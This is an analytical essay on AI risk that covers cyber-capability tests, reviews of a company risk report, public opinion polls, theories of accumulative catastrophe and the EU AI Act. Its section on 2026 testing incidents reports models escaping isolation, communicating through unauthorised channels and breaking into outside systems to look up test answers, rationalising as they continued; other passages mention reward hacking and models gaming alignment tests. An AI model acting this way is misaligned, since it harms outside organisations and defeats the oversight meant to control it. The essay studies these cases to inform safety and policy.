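The December test also had conditions that helped the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse to help with hacking, and no security team was there to respond. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, so they started much like an attacker who already has a foothold. The institute plans to test attacks from outside and from a foothold separately, which should show how much the error mattered. For now, the result does not show that a criminal could break into a bank with the public version of the model. But the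 institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than this range required.

The result came earlier than expected. According to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a model had been expected to solve Zero Energy some time in 2027.

Records of real attacks have changed more slowly. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but the attackers were exploiting weaknesses that defenders already knew about, largely with existing hacking software and cheap models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency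 seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). So far, AI seems mainly to have made ordinary attacks faster and cheaper. Any harm from criminals using the more advanced abilities seen in Zero Energy is still a forecast.

### Why a verdict of low risk expires

Progress this fast is a problem for anyone judging whether a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of 15 July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a group that evaluates advanced AI. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate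 for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked the company's reasoning but did not independently test its models. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing from it.

A judgment that risk is low because a model's abilities are limited holds only while those limits remain. A severe loss of control requires ability, tendency and opportunity. Suppose assessors think there is a 1 percent chance that a model could undermine its overseers, a 20 percent chance that it would tend to do so if it could, and a 50 percent chance that its users give it the opportunity. If the three are independent, the risk is 0.1 percent. If the next model is 90 percent likely to have the ability and the other two estimates stay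 the same, the risk rises to 9 percent, without any new evidence about the model's tendencies.

The review appeared 97 days after the date Anthropic's report covered. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every seven months, it grew by more than a third in that time. One limitation Anthropic lists for its argument is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

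AI may also make these verdicts outdated sooner by speeding up AI research. The more of that research AI does, the sooner a stronger model is likely to replace the one that assessors have just examined. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

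Good evidence about a model's goals would probably support a longer-lasting verdict on its risk, but such evidence is hard to get. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that when a model does well on a company's alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has taught it to game them. Cotra thinks it is difficult to limit the risk with confidence even over a few months. In the meantime, assessors could state in advance which test result would invalidate their verdict. A test like Zero Energy could work, since a model from July failed it and two later ones passed.

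Greater capability does not raise every risk. In the hiring experiment, newer models no longer favoured White-coded names. A model that can find flaws in software can also help the people who repair them. Assessors therefore need to measure each kind of harm again as models become more capable.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Most people will judge AI's risks without ever reading a model evaluation. *Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, summarises research on how people judge hazards without such evidence. Slovic and other researchers asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to pesticides, on qualities such as how new and how controllable they seemed. Two groups of qualities explained most of the differences in the ratings. People *dreaded* a hazard if it seemed uncontrollable, could kill many people at once, or put some people in danger for the benefit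 of others. They found it *unfamiliar* if it was new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to show its effects. Both raised perceived risk, but dread had the larger effect and also made people want stricter regulation.

Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth and put motor vehicles first. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths from each hazard, much more so than the other groups' rankings did.

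An AI system that escapes human control has nearly every quality that Slovic linked to high perceived risk. A biased hiring tool has few of them, so people will probably find it less frightening even if it is much more likely to affect them. The public isn't simply wrong to react this way. Slovic thought that ordinary people's idea of risk included legitimate concerns, such as fairness and the chance of a catastrophe, that a count of annual deaths leaves out. The experts in these studies also had death statistics to rely on, and nobody has those for an AI catastrophe.

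Slovic used the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to explain why an incident that does little direct harm can have large effects. The accident caused few if any deaths, but people took it as a sign that the industry did not understand its own technology, and the consequences for the industry lasted years. The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 also did limited damage but was a serious warning, so a strong public reaction to it would not be unreasonable.

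In two polls, people more familiar with AI were more concerned that it would cause human extinction, though unfamiliarity might be expected to make a danger seem greater. In an early YouGov poll, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, but non-users were also less concerned about some other causes of extinction. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a similar pattern among 1,110 adults surveyed in late 2024. Overall, 36 percent were concerned about extinction from AI, compared with 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI.

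Using AI may show people how capable it is. But people already interested in AI probably use it more and read more about its dangers, and these surveys cannot separate the two explanations.

### How American opinion changed from 2023 to 2026

Pew Research Center has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited, according to its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. The latest survey ran from 22 to 28 June 2026, just before the July escape. Models improved enormously from 2023 to 2026, but the average level of concern hardly changed. New exposure to AI explains this pattern better than new evidence does, because the one large rise came in the year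 after ChatGPT's release, when many people were first encountering chatbots.

Concern about extinction, by contrast, rose among liberals but barely changed among conservatives. In November 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth", a question it has continued to ask. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By 2026, the figures were 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives, a gap of 17 points.

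YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious.

Polls from the same few months can also give very different impressions because their questions differ. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) covers a poll about how likely extinction is. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured concern about a possible threat to human survival. AP-NORC, in a poll described in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), asked about the speed of development.

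| Poll | Date in 2026 | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% said it was likely |
| YouGov | 18 to 21 September | Americans, by party | How serious the risks of AI are | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans |
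| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC, in Scripps News | Published 8 October | Adults | Speed of AI development | 64% said "too fast" |

The 27 percent and the 73 percent are compatible. Someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance could call it unlikely and also say they are very concerned, because a 5 percent chance of everyone dying is alarming. The words "could potentially" also make it easy to agree. Questions about concern also combine how likely people think an outcome is with how bad they think it would be, so two people who answer "somewhat concerned" may have very different probabilities in mind.

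People are still more likely to worry about present harms than about extinction. In another YouGov survey, about technology in general, 41 percent of respondents were concerned that it would end the human race, while 84 percent were concerned about its effect on misinformation and 83 percent about its effect on personal privacy.

### The warnings of September 2026

Several of the autumn polls followed public warnings from people who worked on AI. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, then put the chance of extinction at more than 10 percent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). *AISN #81* (2026), a newsletter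 from the Center for AI Safety, reports that this was his personal estimate for the next decade and that he considered current models low-risk.

The models of 2026 may be fairly safe because they cannot yet do enough harm, but that is little evidence that the models of 2030 will be safe. This is why the two parts of Hubinger's view are compatible and why METR's verdict holds only for a limited time.

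These warnings deserve some weight because people inside a company see results that outsiders do not. Coxon gave up a job at a leading laboratory, which also suggests sincerity, though a sincere person can still be mistaken. Hubinger's figure did not come from a new measurement. It lies between the 3 percent chance of extinction by 2100 that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament and Irving's estimate of about 50 percent, so it does little to settle the disagreement.

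The polls do not show whether the warnings frightened the public. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's figure of 73 percent followed less than two weeks later. The escape in July, the incidents that came after it and the companies' decisions to slow some of their training all happened within about three months of each other, so a poll taken after all of them cannot show which one changed people's minds, or whether those people were already worried.

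One comparison suggests that the warnings had little effect on everyday attitudes. In September, 53 percent of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, nearly the same share as in March. The effect on fears about survival could still have been larger, because someone who became much more afraid of extinction might still expect AI to be useful at work. To establish a cause, researchers would need an experiment, or at least a survey that questioned the same people before and after the warnings.

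### Experts and voters

In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked AI experts and registered American voters about 18 risks, from bias and misinformation to the collapse of civilisation. The voters thought the risks were more likely and more harmful than the experts did, and they wanted slower development. Both groups preferred international oversight to oversight by national governments or companies. In a Pew survey published in April 2025, 56 percent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public.

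Some experts have since moved closer to the voters. Cotra reports that after the incidents of 2026, a number of researchers and industry leaders came to think the danger of losing control was urgent enough to justify slowing development soon. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 47 percent of Americans wanted companies to slow down, and another 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Experts who speak out in public may not be typical of their profession, so Cotra's report is only weak evidence that the average expert's view has changed.

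The public and experts may not differ much about which dangers are greatest. When asked to choose, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents doing so on their own. Experts in the Delphi study likewise rated cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm as somewhat more likely to cause a catastrophe than misaligned AI.

When experts and voters disagree, the experts usually know more about how an AI system might fail and how likely that is. But they have no special authority on how many jobs or years of medical progress people should give up to make a failure less likely.

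### Why many worried people do not act

In Jain's poll, 27 percent of voters thought that AI would probably cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters expected extinction but did not name AI, so more than nine in ten of those who expected it ranked other problems higher. Some may have given the pollster an answer they had never thought through. Others may believe it but see no way to prevent it by voting, while they have rent and medical bills to pay now.

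In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang found that telling people advanced AI would arrive sooner barely changed their views on what the government should do. They were testing a version of the idea that people would support more action if extinction didn't seem so far away. They randomly assigned American adults to read different predictions of when AI would be able to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, some within a few years and some decades away. Random assignment let them measure the effect of the date itself, which an ordinary poll cannot do.

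Perhaps the respondents did not believe the early dates, or perhaps their views on policies such as retraining depended more on what they thought governments were for. The experiment is a limited guide to extinction risk, because it was about jobs and because a single short text is much weaker than years of news. Still, it suggests that campaigners should not expect much from just announcing that the danger is near.

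The subject of a warning may matter more. In a 2025 message test, warnings about jobs and children mobilised people more than warnings about extinction. Slovic's work explains how large a risk seems to people, not whether they will act on it, so people could dread extinction more and still be less mobilised by warnings about it. Parents may find it easier to imagine helping their own children than saving the species. Officials who respond mainly to the loudest public demands would therefore tend to neglect dangers that people fear but do not campaign about.

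The test does not show that extinction is less likely or matters less. If Hoes and Gilardi are right that reading about existential risk does not reduce people's concern about present harms, campaigners also don't have to choose one subject for fear of weakening the other.

### Telling evidence, exposure and values apart

Suppose a voter was not worried about AI in 2023 but is now. If the Zero Energy test changed the voter's mind, the cause is new evidence, and other people who hear of the result should also revise their estimates unless they had expected it. If the voter has started using an AI agent at work and finds its abilities unsettling, the cause is new exposure. Exposure may provide some evidence, as when a person who loses money to a cloned voice learns how convincing the technology is, but one experience is very weak evidence of how often such things happen. If the voter has had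 a child and now cares more about the world in 2060, the voter's values have changed but nothing about AI has, and no test could show that the voter is mistaken.

New evidence alone does not easily explain the division between liberals and conservatives, because both groups had access to the same test results and reports of escapes. They may have followed different news or trusted different people to interpret it. Liberals may also have come to give the danger more weight while judging its probability much as conservatives do. Few individuals may even have changed their minds, since the people who call themselves liberal in 2026 are not all the same people who did in 2023.

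Pollsters could learn more by splitting the question about concern into separate questions about how likely people think extinction is, where they have heard about it, and how much they would give up to make it less likely. If liberals and conservatives gave the same probabilities but would give up different amounts, their disagreement would be mainly about values.

Officials also need to respond to each case differently. Where people disagree about evidence, better tests can help, such as a version of Zero Energy with human defenders. Where a few vivid cases have alarmed people, officials can publish reliable figures on how common those cases are. But if people disagree about how much progress to give up for safety, more testing will not help, and they have to settle the disagreement politically. Officials can get some guidance on that choice from a Quinnipiac University Poll in which 86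 percent of Americans would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed.

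## Can today's harms add up to a catastrophe?

Many small harms, such as frequent fraud, could together weaken a society until it cannot cope with a crisis. Governments usually treat such harms and an unlikely catastrophe as separate problems when weighing them, but if the harms do add up in this way, anyone who puts up with them is also accepting a larger risk. Small and large malfunctions may also have the same causes, a possibility raised by the incidents of 2026 in which AI models broke into outside systems during testing.

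### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Most accounts of existential risk from AI describe a *decisive* catastrophe, in which one abrupt event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the best-known example, a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips takes every resource it can and prevents people from switching it off. It does this without malice, because resources and survival are useful for almost any goal, an idea philosophers call instrumental convergence.

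*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts this with an *accumulative* catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken economies, governments and public trust until a shock they could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change builds up in a similar way, from emissions that each do no noticeable damage.

Kasirzadeh explains the process with systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. It starts with a local disturbance, such as a fault in one AI model. The disturbance then spreads to whatever depends on that model, much as the failure of one power station can spread through a grid. Next, disturbances amplify one another. For example, a government that increases AI surveillance may provoke resistance and respond with still more surveillance. Finally, the system crosses a critical threshold, beyond which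 even a small disturbance causes a sudden and lasting change.

Kasirzadeh's scenario, the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 percent of people control over 70 percent of the world's wealth, and fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, riots break out, and distrust prevents people from cooperating to restore order. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

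The scenario shows how the steps could fit together, but not how likely they are. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier harms contributed to the collapse. A modest shock, such as the failure of one large bank, would have illustrated accumulation better.

Kasirzadeh concludes that the two kinds of catastrophe need different institutions. Guarding against a decisive catastrophe would require central control similar to the rules on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI development and coordinated emergency plans. For an accumulative one, governments would need a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for dangers to the whole banking system. A government could support both approaches. Kasirzadeh also wants researchers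 to study how social harms combine as much as they study how a superintelligence might fail, and sees no inherent reason to think an accumulative catastrophe is less plausible. That is a good reason to investigate accumulation, but justifying equal effort would also require some estimate of how large each risk is.

### AI as a risk factor

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) had already made the more modest claim that existing AI could make other catastrophes more likely. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's term *existential risk factor* for something that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, or makes people less able to respond to one, without being such a catastrophe itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which could lead them to use nuclear weapons or develop worse ones.

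AI could be a risk factor even without human-level abilities, because it changes who has power over whom. States that see AI as a race may cooperate less, take fewer precautions and invest in autonomous weapons. Surveillance gives governments more power over citizens, while large technology companies can resist governments that try to regulate them. When Australia proposed in 2021 that platforms should pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country.

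A risk factor can matter even if its effect on each danger is small. Suppose humanity faces five independent dangers, each with a 1 percent chance of causing extinction this century. If rivalry over AI raised each chance to 1.2 percent, the total risk would rise by about one percentage point, even though no AI system would directly cause any of the five. But AI could also lower such risks, for example by helping scientists detect a pandemic early. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen identify ways AI could add to the danger, but they deliberately did not assess its net effect.

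### Gradual disempowerment

A society could also lose control of its future while everything seemed to be working. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Workers have received around 60 percent of American GDP for more than a century, so firms have had a reason to make what workers want to buy. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

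If AI can do most work better and more cheaply, that need disappears. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that do not, and states face similar pressure from their rivals. Workers lose income and the power to strike. A government funded by taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, like oil-rich states whose revenue does not depend on their citizens. Elections might continue, but officials would rely on AI to draft, interpret and enforce laws that few people understood.

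Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs. They argue that taxing AI and sharing the proceeds could just move the problem, because people living on state payments would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Pensioners rely on the state and can still influence it, but their governments still need workers.

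| Account | What AI does | What completes the catastrophe | AI required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | One system acts against human interests | The system's own actions | Far more capable than people |
| Accumulative | Many systems cause harms that weaken institutions | A shock the institutions can no longer absorb | Could be fairly limited |
| Risk factor | AI makes another danger more likely or harder to handle | The other danger, such as nuclear war | Existing systems may be enough |
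| Gradual disempowerment | AI replaces human labour and judgement | People lose the means to regain influence; no shock is needed | Able to replace people in most roles |

These differences affect which warning signs to look for. Before an accumulative collapse, essential services would probably fail more often and take longer to restore. During gradual disempowerment, services might improve and the economy might grow quickly, so the usual signs of trouble would be missing.

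### What happened in the 2026 tests

In several cases that came to light in 2026, models that were supposed to attack practice targets reached real systems instead. Both the way people had set up the tests and the models' behaviour were partly to blame.

In the July case, the models broke out of the isolation themselves. OpenAI reports that they also communicated through unauthorised channels and broke into parts of the company's own research systems and Hugging Face's. They obtained limited private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset, but did not affect OpenAI's customer data or services. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the tasks the models discussed with one another were among those 198.

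OpenAI's precautions were also inadequate. The company had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests. The current version of that monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. In a later test, the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

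*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes incidents that Anthropic found when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the connection open. The models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. One model reached several hundred rows of a company's real data, and another released harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. At that point Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment.

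Anthropic later revised that judgement, after finding a fourth incident and studying the first three more closely. Researchers replayed parts of the most serious case with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real hardly changed the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another case, the model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that the company was part of the exercise. The model in the remaining case stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but in most replays it continued. Anthropic now sees both recklessness in the models and a biased form of reasoning that interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on.

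The models reached outside systems because the setup was faulty, and their own behaviour is part of the reason they kept attacking those systems. A correct setup would have prevented these incidents, but it would not have changed how the models behave when they have real access. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack.

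Britain's AI Security Institute found more cases in its own tests. OpenAI says the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, to imitate the conditions of a real attacker, and had switched off some safeguards. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute is now building controls to restrict that access and adding live monitoring to stop harmful agents before they reach outside systems.

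### Are small malfunctions early forms of large ones?

The July escape grew out of a much more ordinary failure. Developers train models by rewarding success, and models sometimes learn to earn the reward in ways nobody intended. In an older example, an AI playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating, such as searching for hidden files, became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the escape, and that training then reinforced them. The models later broke into Hugging Face largely to look up answers to a test. This was the same kind of failure as in the boat game, but the newer models could do far more damage.

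Some of the models' behaviour also resembled the decisive scenario. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and looked for access and credentials that might help the group, much as instrumental convergence would predict. Many carried on for days after finding the answer because they wrongly believed the test required more. But others refused to take part, and in its cases Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to evade oversight and no goals beyond the assigned task.

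The behaviour does not always get worse in newer models, either. In a simulation of Anthropic's most serious case, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. But if the newer models faced such situations three times as often, they would do slightly more harm in total. The simulation may also be a poor guide to real behaviour, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were not real.

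A small malfunction is an early form of a large one if both have the same cause and the small one does less damage only because the system lacks ability or access. The testing incidents fit this description fairly well, but biased hiring does not, because a more capable screening tool would not turn bias into a loss of control. If biased hiring ever contributes to a catastrophe, it will probably do so by adding to inequality and distrust, as in Kasirzadeh's account. The testing incidents are weak evidence that harms accumulate, because both companies strengthened their monitoring afterwards and may now be better prepared.

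### Telling accumulation from ordinary harm

Most harms do not accumulate, because people repair the damage or adapt to it. Spam once made up most of the world's email, and filters reduced it to a nuisance. A simple model shows when repair stops working. Let *D* be unrepaired damage, and suppose that AI adds a fixed amount of harm each year. In the model, people repair 25 percent of the damage a year when there is little of it, but the rate falls by 0.25 percentage points for each unit of damage, because damaged institutions are worse at repair. People therefore repair *D* × (0.25 − 0.0025*D*) units a year.

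If AI adds 4 units of damage a year, the total settles at 20 units, where people repair 20 percent of it, or 4 units, each year. New harm and repair also balance at 80 units, a tipping point above which repair falls behind and the damage grows every year. A society at 20 units can therefore survive any sudden shock smaller than 60 units.

| New harm per year | Repair rate with little damage | Damage settles at | Tipping point | Shock it can survive |
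|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 20 | 80 | Up to 60 |
| 6 | 25% | 40 | 60 | Up to 20 |
| 6 | 30% | About 25 | About 95 | Up to about 69 |

Raising the yearly harm by half, from 4 to 6, reduces the largest shock the society can survive by two-thirds. The damage is stable in both cases, so people might not notice how much closer they were to collapse. If the yearly harm rose above 6.25 with the lower repair rate, the damage would grow even without a shock.

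These numbers are invented, but the model suggests checking whether recovery is slowing down. After a small setback, the society in the first row would take a little over four years to repair half of the extra damage, while the society in the second row would take more than thirteen. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), which Kasirzadeh cites, the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed looking for this kind of slowdown. Officials could compare how long hospitals, banks or election offices take to recover from similar AI incidents in different years. If incidents became more common but recovery stayed as fast, society would probably be absorbing the harm. A slowdown would be more worrying, though it could have other causes, such as budget cuts.

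Officials should also look for connections that let one failure cause others. In 2025, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, found that generative AI depends on a few suppliers of chips, cloud services and models, according to the World Internet Conference. If many banks rely on the same supplier, one interruption could affect all of them at once.

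In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes feedback that makes harm worse but leaves out feedback that limits it. For example, people resist technologies that threaten them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička also considers a uniform worldwide decline unlikely because institutions differ. The European Union's tradition of social protection, for instance, may help it absorb job losses.

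This is somewhat unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for partial recoveries and argues that the capacity for self-correction weakens over time. But the MISTER scenario assumes that weakening, which is the part of the account that most needs evidence. Resistance also does not guarantee safety. The machine-breakers had little lasting success, and Jedlička warns that conflict over AI could cause serious disruption even before very advanced AI arrives.

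None of these accounts gives a figure for the point at which accumulated harm becomes dangerous. Kasirzadeh says that setting such a threshold would take risk assessment, historical precedents, expert opinion and regular updating, and leaves the task for later work. Kulveit and colleagues propose things to measure but no danger level. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10 percent of the world's population, but this describes the size of a disaster, not how close one is. Without an agreed danger level, people can interpret any bad year to fit what they already believe about whether a collapse is coming.

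### Does the account stretch "existential" too far?

A collapse counts as existential only if humanity never recovers. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, but Europe recovered. Grey and Segerie cite an argument that an irrecoverable collapse of civilisation is possible but extremely unlikely.

Kasirzadeh replies that past civilisations were much less connected than ours, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. The pandemic shows how far a shock can spread, but not that the damage would be permanent. The world recovered, partly because the same connections let scientists share data and companies ship vaccines.

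If accumulated harms had a 10 percent chance of causing a global collapse this century, and humanity had a 1 percent chance of not recovering from it, the existential risk would be 0.1 percent. There would still be a 9.9 percent chance of a collapse that humanity recovered from, which would be one of the worst disasters in history. That is a good reason to prevent harms from accumulating, even if "existential" is too strong a word. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version, "accumulative AI catastrophic risk", which seems to describe the MISTER scenario better.

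*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) drops the claim about existential risk. It uses "accumulative" for risks that develop through people's repeated interactions with AI, and argues that these deserve sustained attention alongside existential ones. This usage is easier to defend because a harm can build up and be serious without threatening civilisation.

Gradual disempowerment is more plausibly existential, because people would lose the means of reversing it. But this depends on whether AI-run states could suppress resistance almost everywhere, and on how much people value control over their future. Kulveit and colleagues consider even a comfortable loss of influence an enormous loss of human potential, though someone who cares mainly about health and comfort might disagree. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen avoid this difficulty by writing about risk factors, which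 only have to make some other existential catastrophe more likely.

### Resilience and tracking trends

If harms can accumulate, a society can protect itself both by preventing each harm and by becoming more resilient, meaning better able to keep essential services running during a shock and to recover afterwards. In the last row of the model's table, raising the repair rate from 25 to 30 percent increases the largest shock the society can survive from 20 units to about 69. Cutting the yearly harm by a third would increase it slightly less.

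Resilience measures include backup power, more than one supplier for important AI services, and hospital staff who can still work when the software fails. These measures help against unpredicted shocks, including ones unrelated to AI. But they cost money and go unused most of the time, so firms under competitive pressure tend to neglect them, and governments may have to require them.

Resilience would do little against a superintelligence that could defeat every backup. It also would not be enough against gradual disempowerment, because restoring a service does not restore people's influence over it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore also want limits on AI's influence and stronger human control over important decisions, though they acknowledge that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

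Slow changes also need the kind of long-term monitoring that the World Internet Conference recommends. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's and AI's shares of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much those systems spend without supervision. No single figure would be enough, since labour's share, for example, can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

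Monitoring helps only if somebody acts on what it shows. A team at OpenAI noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, about seven weeks before the company discovered the break-in, but the leaders handling a related outage in July did not understand its significance. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Governments would need a similar rule for slow trends in employment or public trust, with a danger level and a response agreed years in advance.

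## How do laws and company policies separate the two?

Laws on AI rarely mention "short-term" or "long-term" risk. Companies must be able to follow a legal duty and courts must be able to enforce it, so each duty needs a trigger that somebody can check. Most AI laws base duties either on what people use a system for, such as deciding whom to hire, or on how powerful a model is and how large a disaster it could cause. The first trigger mainly covers harms that people call short-term and the second those they call long-term, although neither refers to when a harm would happen.

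### Uses and models in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act uses both triggers. A system is *high-risk* if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, education, credit and policing. Capability doesn't affect this classification, so a small model that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while a far more powerful one that helps people write emails is not.

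The EU AI Act attributes systemic risk to a model rather than to any particular use of it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

| | High-risk uses | Systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The system's purpose | The model's capabilities, presumed from training compute |
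| Who must act | Mainly the system's provider, with some duties for the organisation using it | The model's developer |
| Main duties | Risk management, checks on data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy | Model evaluations, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, cybersecurity |
| Start of duties | 2 December 2027 for listed purposes; 2 August 2028 for regulated products | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |

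These dates are the reverse of what the labels "short-term" and "long-term" suggest. Developers of the most capable models have had duties since August 2025, but firms that sell hiring software have until December 2027, 28 months later. The hiring software firms' duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before that date.

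The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a summary of the law and its timetable, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of these standards only in October 2026. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models. Developers of these models can instead follow a voluntary code of practice. The Commission treats the code as a practical way to comply, but developers who follow it do not get the same presumption.

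So the EU waited for standards before regulating familiar harms but regulated less familiar ones without waiting. This is defensible, because only a few companies train models above the threshold and they can negotiate over a code, whereas many thousands of firms sell or use high-risk systems. Waiting also does less harm where people already have other remedies, and European discrimination and data-protection law applies to hiring software in the meantime. But *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic, because the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the EU has delayed the requirements without fixing that.

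Under the code's chapter on safety, every signatory must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

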